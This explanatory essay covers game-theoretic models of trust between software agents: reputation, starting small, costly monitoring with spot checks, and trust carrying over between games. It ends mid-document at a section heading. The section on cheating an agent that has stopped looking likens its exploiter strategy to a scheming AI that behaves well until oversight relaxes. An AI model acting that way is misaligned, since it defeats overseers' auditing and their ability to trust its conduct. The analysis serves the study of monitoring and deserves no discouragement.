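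Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so the true number is probably much smaller. In one of their examples, a player that is certain it faces tit-for-tat should defect only in the last round, but the formula allows for defection in the last ten.

It is easier to see why cooperation stops by looking at the last two weeks. A selfish valve maker's agent cheats in both. The pump maker's agent will send rejects in the final week anyway, so in the week before it compares the following totals:

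| Last two moves | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Sound parts, then rejects | 5 | −5 |
| Rejects twice | 3 | −2 |

The pump maker's agent sends sound parts only if it is more than 60% confident that its partner plays tit-for-tat. Its confidence starts at 10% and can get that high by the last two weeks only if about 93% of selfish partners would have cheated by then. Otherwise, the pump maker's agent will stop cooperating before most selfish partners do.

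For most of the contract, therefore, m is 1. The pump maker's agent learns nothing from its partner's record, and both agents still do well by cooperating. In a variant of the model, they cooperate even though the pump maker's agent knows that its partner is selfish, because the partner isn't sure that it knows. The partner plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the pump maker's agent, which pretends to be deceived because it earns more that way. An observer would see two years of sound crates, although neither agent is deceived about the other.

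People seem to behave somewhat as the model predicts. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in an experiment and judged that it predicts behaviour well.

However, the result assumes that both players reason correctly about each other's reasoning and can see every move. It also depends on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect each other of preferring mutual cooperation to cheating. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one possible equilibrium, but there are others without such cooperation. If only one player has this suspicion, both defect from the start.

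Kreps and colleagues assumed that players suspect their partner might be playing tit-for-tat. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, puts rational players into an evolutionary model that generates this uncertainty. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that cooperation also becomes possible if the players' common knowledge of the number of rounds is very slightly imperfect.

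### A reputation for not yielding

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, note that players may want to look "tough" or "benevolent" early in a game. The theory gives much firmer guarantees to players who want to look tough than to those who want to look benevolent.

Suppose the pump maker plays the chicken game with a new valve maker every Monday, and each newcomer has seen the whole record. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) study a long-lived player in this position in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. They assume its opponents see some chance, however small, that it will always play the single strategy it would most like to be committed to. They prove a lower bound on the player's payoff in every equilibrium. As the player becomes more patient, this bound approaches the payoff it would get if everyone knew it was committed to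 that strategy.

In chicken, the pump maker's agent would like to be committed to defecting. Suppose the newcomers start with a 10% belief that it always defects. A newcomer yields if it thinks defection is more likely than not. Each time a newcomer thinks defection is less likely than that and then receives rejects, the belief that the agent always defects at least doubles, from 10% to 20%, then 40%, then 80%. It cannot double again, so at most three newcomers will refuse to yield. At a continuation probability of 0.9, the pump maker's agent can expect a total payoff of at least 18.3, compared with 10 from mutual cooperation.

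The same theorem doesn't help the agent in the prisoner's dilemma. A partner that plays only once will ship rejects no matter what it believes, so the agent's best commitment is to ship rejects too, which gives it a payoff of −1 a week.

Levine and Fudenberg add a qualification for games in which the players don't move at the same time. For example, a buyer may decide whether to order parts before the seller chooses their quality. If nobody orders, nobody finds out that the seller would have delivered good parts, so a distrusted seller may never get the chance to build a record.

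Partners that keep coming back are harder to convince. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, asks when the guarantee survives if both players are long-lived. A long-lived partner may refuse to give the best reply to a stubborn agent even if it is sure what the agent will do next. It may want to test the agent, or fear that changing its own behaviour will bring something worse later.

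Schmidt's 1992 working-paper version gives an example in which both players want to coordinate, and player one gets 10 whenever they do. There is a 10% chance that player one is committed to the good move and a 10% chance that it is indifferent to its payoffs. In one equilibrium, player two coordinates for nineteen rounds, refuses in the twentieth and repeats the pattern, so player one averages 9.5. Player two would gain by coordinating every time, but it fears that an indifferent player one would punish the change. Player one can't prove that it isn't indifferent, because the committed, indifferent and ordinary types all make the same moves.

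This fear disappears if player two is already getting its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that player one can force on it. Schmidt therefore defines a game of conflicting interests as one in which player one's favourite commitment holds player two to that payoff. In such a game, a sufficiently patient player one gets at least its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. Schmidt shows that in games that fail this condition, apart from some trivial ones, other outcomes are possible no matter how patient player one is.

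Chicken meets the condition. The pump maker's agent does best by committing to defect every week, which earns it 4 if its partner yields. The partner gets −1 by yielding, which is also the lowest payoff the agent can force on it, because the partner can always yield.

The prisoner's dilemma also meets the condition, but a reputation for always defecting doesn't benefit the agent. Always defecting holds the partner down to its minimum of −1, but the agent also gets −1, which it could get without any reputation. Schmidt remarks that the problem in this game is to commit to cooperating. A commitment to tit-for-tat doesn't meet the condition, because a partner that cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 1 a week, well above its minimum.

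Schmidt wanted a result that holds whatever other types the partner thinks possible, because Fudenberg and Maskin had shown in 1986 how much the choice of types matters. A theorist can support almost any outcome in a repeated game by assuming a small chance that a player is of a suitably chosen odd type. That is a serious problem for the cooperation Kreps and colleagues derived, which depends on the odd player playing tit-for-tat. Schmidt's guarantee for stubborn players avoids the problem, but there is no matching guarantee for kind ones.

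The theorem is also limited because it requires the stubborn agent to be much more patient than its partner. With a 10% belief and a partner that discounts at 0.9 a week, Schmidt's formula allows for more than 200,000 weeks of resistance in the chicken game, compared with three when each partner plays only once. The proof isn't designed to give a tight bound, so real resistance could be far shorter. But in the weekly swaps, both agents discount the future because the swaps may end. Neither is more patient than the other, so the theorem gives no guarantee to either.

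### When both agents want to look stubborn

Chicken is symmetrical, so the valve maker's agent can use the same tactic. Game theorists call the result a war of attrition, in which each side keeps taking losses in the hope that the other will give up first.

Suppose each agent believes there is a 10% chance that the other is a program that can only defect. Otherwise, the other is an ordinary agent that decides each week whether to hold out or yield. If one agent yields alone, it keeps yielding. If both yield in the same week, they cooperate from then on. With a continuation probability of 0.9, winning is worth 40, losing is worth −10, and each week of fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 4.

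An ordinary agent is indifferent between holding out and yielding if it thinks its partner has about a 6% chance of yielding this week. If the chance were much higher, every ordinary agent would hold out for the prize, and if it were much lower, every ordinary agent would yield, so in a balanced contest each side yields at about that rate. Because yielding is so rare, holding out is weak evidence of stubbornness. After the first crash, an agent's belief that its partner can only defect rises from 10% to 10.6%, and it would take about 37 crashes for the agent to become certain. Nearly half of these contests would have six or more crashes.

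An ordinary agent that enters the contest expects a total of about −8.8, barely better than the −10 it would get by permanently yielding to a stubborn partner and far below the 10 from mutual cooperation. Between evenly matched agents, the losses from fighting cancel out nearly all of the value of the prize.

A small lead in reputation changes this. Suppose the pump maker's agent has a 20% chance of being the stubborn program and the valve maker's agent has only a 10% chance. Both agents must become certain at about the same time that the other is stubborn, because an ordinary agent yields as soon as it is certain. The valve maker's agent starts behind, so holding out in the first week must roughly double the belief that it is stubborn, which can happen only if it yields that week about half the time. Schmidt similarly finds that, in games where each player would like to keep the other's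 payoff low, reputation helps only a player that is sufficiently more patient than the other or sufficiently more likely to be committed.

### Starting small

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent wants to find out whether its partner reciprocates, preferably without losing much. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who are unsure of each other's motives and can show reliability only through actions. They become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful services. The paper also describes when they benefit from exploiting their reputation.

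Agents can limit the loss by starting with less than a full crate. A 10% belief is below the one-in-six that tit-for-tat needs at a continuation probability of 0.9, so playing it with full crates from the start has an expected score 1.2 points lower than always defecting. Suppose the agents begin with a tenth of a crate, move to full crates if both send sound parts, and stop trading if either cheats. An agent that cooperates can then lose at most 0.3 in the first week, and tit-for-tat comes out 0.6 points ahead, provided that every untrustworthy partner cheats straight away. A small order also gives a distrusted seller a chance to deliver sound parts.

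But an untrustworthy partner may not cheat straight away. Suppose the valve maker is about to drop the product line, so its agent puts the chance of each further swap at one half and expects the swaps to end once it cheats. It can get 0.4 by cheating now on a tenth of a crate, or an expected 2.1 by sending sound parts this week and cheating on a full crate next week. So it waits, and the pump maker's agent reaches the first full crate with its 10% belief unchanged.

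The remedy is to raise the stakes slowly. This opportunist prefers to cheat now if the next swap will be less than one and a half times the size of this one. If the swaps grow by slightly less than half each week, they reach a full crate in the seventh week, but the opportunist cheats in the first. Slow growth therefore makes m equal to 0 in the formula at the start of this section, and one small crate is enough to show whether an agent is trustworthy. The same crate provides no evidence if the swaps grow fast, because m is then 1.

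*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses this trade-off with many kinds of opportunist. In each period, a principal chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. Gains and losses are proportional to the level, and betrayal ends the relationship. Only the agent knows how much it would gain by betraying. In one set of examples, this gain can be up to 30 times what a period of cooperation is worth at the same level, and it is at least about 11.5 times for any agent that is bound to betray eventually.

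The equations imply that the greediest agents will betray now only if the level is going to rise by less than about 6.8% a period. For the least greedy of the bad agents, the limit is 0.9%. If the level rises at the slower rate, all the bad agents betray in the first period. At the faster rate, they can all wait until the level reaches its maximum in period 30 and betray then. The slow schedule is best for a principal that stands to lose more from a betrayal than any agent stands to gain.

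The principal is tempted to abandon the slow schedule and jump straight to full trust after one period of cooperation, because by then it knows that every bad agent has gone. But a bad agent that foresees the jump will cooperate for one period and betray once it is fully trusted. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the principal would never want to change midway. In these schedules the level of trust rises gradually to its maximum, and some cooperation is possible however few good agents there are. If the principal could choose only between no trust and full trust, there would be no cooperation when good agents were rare enough. *Starting Small and Commitment*, an earlier paper by Watson, finds the same benefit when both partners are unsure of each other and set the stakes jointly.

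An agent can start small without solving any equations. In *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*, Roberts and Sherratt (1998) proposed a strategy called "raise the stakes", which invests very little at first and slightly more each time the partner at least matches its investment. If the increases are equal, the stakes grow quickly in percentage terms at first and more slowly later. This suits Hua and Watson's model fairly well, because the greediest agents, which tolerate the fastest growth, are the first to betray.

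People do something similar. In the experiment in *The development of cooperative relationships*, subjects gave money to a partner and the experimenters doubled every gift. Donations rose over successive rounds, both with real partners and with a stooge who always gave the same amount back, and subjects closely matched changes in what their partners gave. Hua and Watson also cite laboratory work by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, whose subjects built trust despite severe uncertainty about their partners when they could start small.

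None of this helps much if the agents don't control the size of the next deal. In *A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity*, Smith and desJardins had software agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a random number multiplied the payoffs in each round. Most rounds were worth little and a few were worth a great deal, which suits an agent that cooperates on small deals and cheats on a big one. Some agents weighed the gain from cheating against the future payoffs they would lose, while tit-for-tat ignored the stakes.

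When each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the calculating agents had no advantage over tit-for-tat. At 80%, those that considered their own expectations of how long the game would last drove tit-for-tat out of the population. The difference may come from how often an agent gains by cheating. If cheating ends cooperation for good, an agent at 90% gains by cheating only when the payoff multiplier is above 9, which happens about once in 8,000 rounds. At 80%, it gains when the multiplier is above 4, which happens about once in 55. A partner could complete dozens of small deals with such an agent, all of them honest, and still have almost no evidence of how it would act in a large one.

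The calculating agents did badly once mistakes were common. When agents carried out their intended move only 80% of the time, and the chance of another round was still 80%, tit-for-tat took over most of the population. Smith and desJardins trace this to the calculating agents' assumption that any partner they had cheated would defect for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat would have gone back to cooperating as soon as the calculating agents did.

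## When can an agent stop checking its partner?

The calculations so far assume that an agent learns for free whether its partner cooperated. But the pump maker's agent only sees a crate arrive. Somebody has to open it and measure the valves before the agent knows whether it received sound parts or rejects. A tit-for-tat agent copies its partner's last move, so it has to pay for an inspection every Monday.

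In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) added the effort of checking a partner's behaviour to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This includes the effort of remembering the partner's record and working out a response. Their everyday examples of checking include making sure that a card payment was for the right amount and noticing that a coffee machine makes worse coffee than it used to. Most earlier models left this effort out, on the assumption that it is small. Han and colleagues argue that checking takes more effort when people trade over the internet, at a distance and with a delay, and more still when one party is a software agent whose workings are hard to see and whose designer may want it to hide something.

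Perret and colleagues later extended the model to chicken and the stag hunt, and allowed agents to make mistakes. They fixed R at 1 and P at 0, and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. On that scale the pump maker's prisoner's dilemma would have a T of 2.5 and an S of −1.5, which is harsher than any game they studied. In a milder game, where T is 1.8, S is −0.8, an inspection costs 0.25 and the agents meet for 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat agents that never make mistakes earn 0.75 a round each, because they spend a quarter of the gains from cooperation on inspecting sound crates. Two agents that always cooperate earn 1 each, though they would have no defence against a cheat.

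### Checking every week, then now and then

Han and colleagues proposed a cheaper rule, which they call trust-based cooperation:

1. The agent starts by playing tit-for-tat. It checks its partner's move in every round and pays the monitoring cost each time.
2. It keeps a running score, which is the number of cooperative moves it has found minus the number of defections.
3. When the score reaches a threshold, θ, the agent starts to cooperate unconditionally. In each round it now checks its partner only with probability p.
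4. If one of these checks turns up a defection, the agent goes back to tit-for-tat, with a check in every round, and never relaxes again.

Suppose θ is 3 and p is 0.25. With a cooperative partner, the agent inspects three times and then about twelve more times over the remaining 47 rounds, so it earns 0.93 a round. If p is 0.04, it inspects only about twice more after the first three and earns 0.98. An agent that always defects gains no more from this rule than from tit-for-tat, because it cheats its partner in the first round and its partner defects from then on.

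The third step is trust, in the sense of checking a partner less. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described trust as a shortcut that saves people from thinking through every way an interaction could go wrong. To measure this kind of trust, an observer has to see the inspections as well as the crates.

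### Cheating an agent that has stopped looking

An agent that stops checking is vulnerable to what Han and colleagues model as trust-based defection, a strategy that cooperates until the threshold and defects in every round after that. A partner using it sends three sound crates, just as an honest partner would, so the first three inspections can't expose it and only the later spot checks can.

With R at 1 and P at 0, the exploiter's average payoff per round against a trust-based cooperator over r rounds is:

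[θ(1 − ε) + T × (1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)) ÷ p] ÷ r

Here ε is the monitoring cost, which the exploiter also pays during the opening rounds. The term that multiplies T is the expected number of rounds in which the exploiter cheats before a check exposes it or the game ends. Once it is exposed, both agents defect and the exploiter gets 0.

When p is 0.25, the exploiter cheats in 4 rounds on average, for a total of 3 × 0.75 + 1.8 × 4 = 9.45, or 0.19 a round. When p is 0.04, it cheats in 21.3 rounds on average, for a total of 40.6, or 0.81 a round.

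| Chance of a check in each round | Each of two trust-based cooperators | Exploiter facing a trust-based cooperator | Trust-based cooperator facing an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| 4% | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.42 |

An agent that checks one round in 25 instead of one in four gains 0.05 a round with an honest partner but loses 0.19 with an exploiter, whose income more than quadruples. The formula assumes the game lasts exactly 50 rounds. If 50 were only the average, with a 98% chance of another round each time, many games would end early, so the exploiter would cheat in about 16 rounds at the lower rate of checking.

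Even when p is 4%, the exploiter earns less than it would by staying honest. With these payoffs, exploitation earns more than trust-based cooperation only when p is below about 2.9%, or one check in 35 rounds. An agent choosing p for its own benefit may not check even that often. If one partner in ten is an exploiter and the rest are honest, the agent does best with a p of about 6.6%. If fewer than 2% of partners are exploiters, it does best by never checking again after the threshold. But if every agent stopped checking, an exploiter would earn 1.74 a round, compared with 0.99 for an honest agent, so exploiters would soon be common again. Each agent's occasional checks help protect the others, but it earns nothing for providing that protection.

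Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to what AI safety researchers call a scheming AI, a system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once its developers relax their oversight. The monitoring cost would then be the cost of auditing the system. They suggest fitting the model to experiments on controlling AI systems but have not done this, so the comparison is still only an analogy.

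### Which strategies spread

The payoffs from one pairing don't determine which strategy will become common, because that depends on who else is around. Both groups of researchers therefore use a model from evolutionary game theory. In a population of 100, every agent follows one of five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, trust-based cooperation or trust-based defection. Its success is its average payoff from playing the others. From time to time, one agent compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with this probability:

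1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The researchers set β, the strength of imitation, at 0.1. An agent that earns 0.19 and meets one that earns 0.93 therefore copies it with a probability of about 52%. This is only slightly above even odds, but the small bias adds up over many comparisons. Very rarely, an agent tries a strategy that nobody else is using, which then either takes over the population or dies out. The researchers calculate the share of time the whole population spends on each strategy in the long run.

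The rate of checking matters more in a population than in a single pairing. Suppose a population contains only trust-based cooperators and exploiters, with the payoffs in the table above. Cooperators that check a quarter of the time out-earn the exploiters once they make up about 27% of the population, but if they check only 4% of the time, they need to make up about 74%.

Perret and colleagues first tested how a monitoring cost of 0.25 affects tit-for-tat when it competes only with the two unconditional strategies. Tit-for-tat became much rarer in every kind of game. The drop was smallest in the prisoner's dilemma and largest in the stag hunt, where tit-for-tat almost disappeared from many of the games. Yet cooperation fell less in the stag hunt, because agents need reciprocity only to get cooperation started. Once most agents cooperate, unconditional cooperators can thrive without checking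 their partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperators rarely last, so nearly all cooperation has to come from conditional cooperators, which bear the monitoring cost.

Adding the two trust-based strategies had these effects:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cooperators when checks have a cost | Trust-based cooperators, with tit-for-tat when checks are cheap | Trust-based and unconditional cooperators | Trust-based and unconditional cooperators |
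| Effect on cooperation without mistakes | More, at every monitoring cost studied | Small, and larger where T is high | Little or none |
| Effect on cooperation with occasional mistakes | More | More | More |
| Effect of cutting p from 0.25 to 0.04 | Less cooperation | More cooperation | More cooperation |

Perret and colleagues attribute the last row to chicken and the stag hunt being more relaxed dilemmas, and the payoffs may explain why that matters. In a stag hunt, T is below R, so an exploiter would earn less than an honest agent even without any checks. In chicken, S is above P, so an agent loses less when its partner cheats and can lose more by finding out. After discovering the cheating, it returns to tit-for-tat and gets −0.25 a round from mutual defection and constant checking, instead of the positive payoff S. In the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to cheat and the damage from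 being cheated are both large, and an agent that rarely checks is exposed to both.

Their chicken games exclude those where T + S is greater than 2R, in which taking turns gives a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation. The pump maker's chicken game is one of those excluded. Two agents that take turns also need to know whether the partner yielded when it was its turn to, but they would never start to trust each other under a rule that counts every defection against the partner.

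In the prisoner's dilemma that Han and colleagues studied, with payoffs T = 2 and S = −1, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy at monitoring costs up to about 0.3. At high costs, always defecting took over. When monitoring costs were low and trusting agents seldom checked their partners, there was less cooperation with the trust-based strategies than without them, because exploiters flourished where tit-for-tat would have kept them out.

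Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying the game's payoffs while keeping the monitoring cost fixed. In games of about 20 rounds, trust-based cooperation did best at medium stakes. At a tenth of the usual stakes, checks cost too much compared with the benefit of cooperating, and most agents always defected. At a thousand times the usual stakes, exploiters dominated. Han and colleagues explain that one successful betrayal was then worth so much that a short game could not make up for it. In longer games, trust survived at higher stakes.

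Part of this last result may come from the imitation rule. The chance of copying depends on the difference in payoffs, so multiplying all payoffs by a thousand also makes agents copy the better earner almost every time. A lone trust-based cooperator earns less than the exploiters around it. Its strategy may still spread by luck when imitation is weak, but has almost no chance when imitation is strong, so the population continues to exploit.

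### When an honest partner makes a mistake

Tit-for-tat has a second weakness that spot checks can reduce. Suppose both purchasing agents play tit-for-tat, and in round 5 the valve maker's agent packs the wrong crate:

| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker's agent | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Valve maker's agent | Cooperate | Defect (mistake) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

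In round 6 the pump maker's agent copies the bad crate, while the valve maker's agent copies the good one it received in round 5. In round 7 they swap roles. Because each agent only copies the other's last move, they keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to leave both agents defecting as to restore cooperation. With a T of 1.8 and an S of −0.8, each agent averages 0.5 a round while they alternate, before monitoring costs, instead of 1.

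Even rare mistakes can cause this. If each agent makes the wrong move 1% of the time, about 63% of pairs will have at least one mistake in 50 rounds. In a long enough game, two tit-for-tat agents end up cooperating only half the time, however rare their mistakes are.

Now suppose that the pump maker's agent is a trust-based cooperator that has passed its threshold and checks a quarter of the time. If the valve maker's agent sends a bad crate by mistake, there is a three-in-four chance that the pump maker's agent doesn't check it. In that case, the pump maker's agent sends sound parts the next week, its partner copies that, and no retaliation follows. If the pump maker's agent makes the mistake, its partner retaliates once, and the pump maker's agent probably won't notice.

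This protection starts only at the threshold. A mistake in round 2 makes two trust-based cooperators alternate like the agents in the table, because both are still playing tit-for-tat. Their running scores then rise and fall by one without reaching 3, so neither begins to trust the other unless another mistake breaks the pattern. After the threshold, an agent that happens to catch an honest mistake returns to tit-for-tat permanently and is again at risk of a feud.

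The agent overlooks an honest partner's mistakes for the same reason that it overlooks an exploiter's cheating. Over the 47 rounds after the threshold, with an honest partner that makes the wrong move 2% of the time, the trade-off looks like this:

| Chance of a check in each round | Rounds in which an exploiter can expect to cheat | Chance of catching an honest partner's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 61% |
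| 25% | 4 | 21% |
| 4% | 21 | 4% |

In the population model, mistakes made trust-based cooperation less common and helped agents that always defect. But trust-based cooperation was still fairly common when agents made the wrong move 5% of the time. Trust-based strategies increased cooperation at error rates up to 10%, and in the prisoner's dilemma they increased it most at 2% to 3%. In the stag hunt, they made little difference without mistakes but increased cooperation when agents could make them.

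### What people do when checks cost money

Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify*, let people decide when to check. They put 152 students into pairs for twelve rounds. In each round, one member, the truster, could take a safe option that gave both 15 tokens, or trust the partner. The partner could reward this, which gave the truster 30 tokens and the partner 25, or keep 50 and leave the truster 5. Some trusters always learned what their partners had done. Others had to ask, either for free or for a fee of 5 tokens, and their partners never learned whether they had asked.

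Trusters trusted 64% of the time when the information came automatically, 69% when they could ask for it for free and 71% when they had to pay for it. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 76 pairs, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. The price had a large effect on checking. When checking was free, trusters checked all 233 moves on which they had trusted their partners. When it cost 5 tokens, they checked 119 out of 254, mostly in the early rounds, and usually didn't check after round 5. They cut back only if they had seen the partner behave well early on. Their behaviour was close to trust-based cooperation, although nobody had given them that rule.

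Some partners behaved rather like the exploiter. When trusters had to pay to see a partner's move, partners expected fewer checks as the game went on. Those who cheated put the chance of a check at 47% on average, compared with 68% among those who cooperated. The trusters' share of the joint earnings fell from 47% in the first six rounds to 39% in the last six. Goeschl and Jarke suspect that some partners were building a reputation good enough to stop the checks as well as to win trust. Such a reputation is worth more to a cheat, who can profit only once if the truster sees every move and never forgives, but may profit for several rounds if the truster has stopped checking.

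The experiment also shows a problem with measuring trust by the absence of checks. On that measure, trusters who could check for free showed no trust, while those who had to pay showed trust on more than half of the occasions. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when Goeschl and Jarke asked how likely their partners were to behave well. The measure depends on the price of a check as well as the truster's confidence, so it can compare two agents fairly only if they face the same price and similar stakes. It worked better among trusters who had to pay, because trusting without a check was more closely associated with confidence in the partner than trusting with a check was.

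As with cooperation, an observer would have to rule out fines and other safeguards as the reason an agent doesn't check. Agents that always defect never check, so Perret and colleagues count only conditional strategies as trusting. Even the exploiter checks three times and then stops, exactly as a very trusting agent would. The observer can tell the two apart only by what they send after they stop checking.

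### What the model holds fixed

The researchers choose θ and p, and the agents never adjust them. Han and colleagues got similar results with thresholds of 5 and 10, but Perret and colleagues would like θ and p to evolve in future models. An agent might then learn to demand a longer record where exploiters are common.

The exploiter also knows exactly when its partner will start to trust it, which Han and colleagues describe as the worst case. If it guessed a threshold of 2 when the real one was 3, it would cheat while its partner was still checking every move, and its total over 50 rounds would be 3.3. With a correct guess, its total would be 9.45 when p is 0.25 and 40.6 when p is 0.04. An agent therefore has good reason to keep its threshold secret.

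In other ways, a trusting agent could meet more dangerous opponents than the exploiter, which starts cheating as soon as it can and then cheats in every round, the quickest way to get caught. With p at 0.04, an agent that passed the threshold and then cheated at random in one round out of ten would average at least 0.97 a round, well above the exploiter's 0.81 and about the same as an honest agent. The model's five strategies don't include this one, or anything like the agents in Smith and desJardins' experiments, which behaved well on small deals and waited for a large one.

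Perret and colleagues acknowledge that their agents all have the same abilities and are equally likely to meet one another. Some software agents, however, may be able to check with fewer resources than their partners, or to predict when a partner will stop checking. The model also assumes that an agent never regains trust once it has lost it, so a single mistake at the wrong time can mean continued inspections until the end of the game.

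## Does trust learned in one game carry over to another?

Suppose the pump maker and the valve maker have swapped sound parts for a year. Both then run down their spare stock, which turns the game from a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. Their agents would now earn more by taking turns than by always cooperating. Each agent has a record of 52 crates of sound parts from its partner, but that record comes from the old game and contains no example of taking turns.

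A tit-for-tat agent would carry only its partner's last move into a new game. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Strategic Interaction* (Juvina, Lebiere and Gonzalez, 2015) describes a program that plays two games with a single mechanism and keeps its trust in a partner when the game changes. Unlike the trust-based cooperators that Han and colleagues studied, it can also regain trust after losing it. Juvina and colleagues built it to explain how people play, using ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and learning.

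### Two running totals

After each round, the program stores its partner's move along with both players' moves from the round before. Before its next move, it looks up what its partner has usually done after the latest pair of moves. If joint cooperation has led to a sound crate nine times and to rejects once, the program predicts a sound crate. It then picks the move with the higher learned value, which depends on the rewards that followed each move in similar situations. The program needs no knowledge of its partner's code, goals or reasoning.

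The program also needs a definition of reward. Juvina, Lebiere and colleagues (2012), in *Generalization of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction*, found with an earlier version that no single definition could reproduce how people played, so they let the definition change during play. It depends on two totals, trust and trust-invest, which both start at zero. Trust tracks how reliable the partner has been. Trust-invest tracks the need to establish trust, and so how willing the program is to take a risk on an unreliable partner.

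| Outcome of the round | Trust | Trust-invest |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Up | No change |
| Program defects, partner cooperates | Up | No change |
| Program cooperates, partner defects | Down | Down |
| Both defect | Down | Up |

The totals determine which of three reward rules applies. With the pump maker's payoffs, the rules favour these moves in a single round:

| Totals | Reward | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
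|---|---|---|---|
| Trust above zero | Own payoff + partner's payoff − partner's previous payoff | Cooperate | Do the opposite of what the partner is expected to do |
| Only trust-invest above zero | Partner's payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Neither above zero | Own payoff − partner's payoff | Defect | Defect |

Under the first rule, the same trust can produce different behaviour in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating adds 2 points to the joint payoff whatever the partner does. In chicken, the joint payoff is 3 if one agent defects and the other yields, 2 if both cooperate and −8 if both defect, so a trusting program learns to do the opposite of its partner. Subtracting the partner's previous payoff discourages the program from letting its partner exploit it. If it yielded in chicken every week, its reward would be 3 − 4 = −1 a week, compared with an average of 1.5 from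 taking turns.

### From mutual defection to a peace offer

The program's actual settings were fitted to human data, but steps of one point are enough to show how it escapes a feud. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that opens with rejects and then copies the program's previous move.

| Round | Program | Partner | Program's payoff | Trust afterwards | Trust-invest afterwards |
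|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After round 1, trust-invest is above zero, so the program's reward is its partner's payoff. It doesn't change its move at once, because its learned values take time to adjust to the new rule. In round 3 it sends sound parts and receives rejects. It scores 3 points less than it would have by defecting again, but it counts the partner's 4 points as its own reward, so it has reason to repeat the offer. The partner reciprocates from round 4, and after round 7 trust is above zero and the program starts to value the joint payoff.

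If the partner had sent rejects again in round 4, trust-invest would have fallen to zero and the program would have gone back to trying to beat its partner. Two rounds of mutual defection would have allowed two failed offers. The next round of mutual defection would allow another, so the program never permanently stops making offers. If trust-invest rises and falls by equal steps, the program could send sound parts to a constant defector in up to half of all rounds.

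### What pairs of people carried over

In the experiment behind the program, 60 pairs of people played 200 rounds of one game and then 200 of the other. The payoffs were more extreme than the pump maker's. In both games, T was 10, R was 1, and the two worst payoffs were −1 and −10. Taking turns in chicken was therefore worth an average of 4.5 a round to each player, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

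Pairs took turns more often in chicken, and learned to do so faster, if they had already played the prisoner's dilemma. They also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma if they had played chicken first.

Some people repeated what had worked in the first game because the second looked similar. Mutual cooperation was more common early in chicken when the prisoner's dilemma had come first, though the difference shrank as the game went on. This doesn't fully explain the carry-over, because a habit of mutual cooperation would keep a pair from taking turns. Juvina and colleagues also found carry-over in both directions. They point out that it would go in only one direction if people were developing strategies in simple games and applying them to more complex ones.

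In the best outcome of each game, both players do well over time and each takes a risk on the other. Juvina and colleagues call this a deep similarity, as opposed to a surface similarity in the moves or payoffs. They think people benefit from it in a second game because they have come to trust each other in the first. The program works the same way. When two agents take turns yielding, the program's trust falls by a step each time it yields and rises by a step each time its partner does. If the program starts chicken with both totals at zero and yields first, its trust immediately drops below zero, and it is then rewarded for defecting. If it brings a trust total of 20 from the first game, it can take turns indefinitely.

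The evidence that trust carries over is suggestive. Pairs that cooperated more in the first game gave each other higher trust ratings after it, and those ratings were correlated with mutual cooperation in the second game (0.28 when it was chicken and 0.47 when it was the prisoner's dilemma). But two people who get on well may cooperate more and report more trust throughout, even if the trust has no effect on their moves. The carry-over from chicken to the prisoner's dilemma could also be partly habit, since many pairs had cooperated in chicken too. The extra turn-taking in chicken is the only result that clearly rules out habit, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

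A fuller account of the research, *Reciprocal Trust Mediates Deep Transfer of Learning Between Games of Strategic Interaction* (2013), makes the causal claim in its title. To test it, researchers would need to change the partner between games. *Game-Specific and Player-Specific Knowledge Combine to Drive Transfer of Learning Between Games* describes such an experiment, in which some people keep the same programmed partner for the second game and others get a new one. Trust in a particular partner should help only the people who keep that partner, while lessons about the games should help both groups.

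### Predicting 320 people in advance

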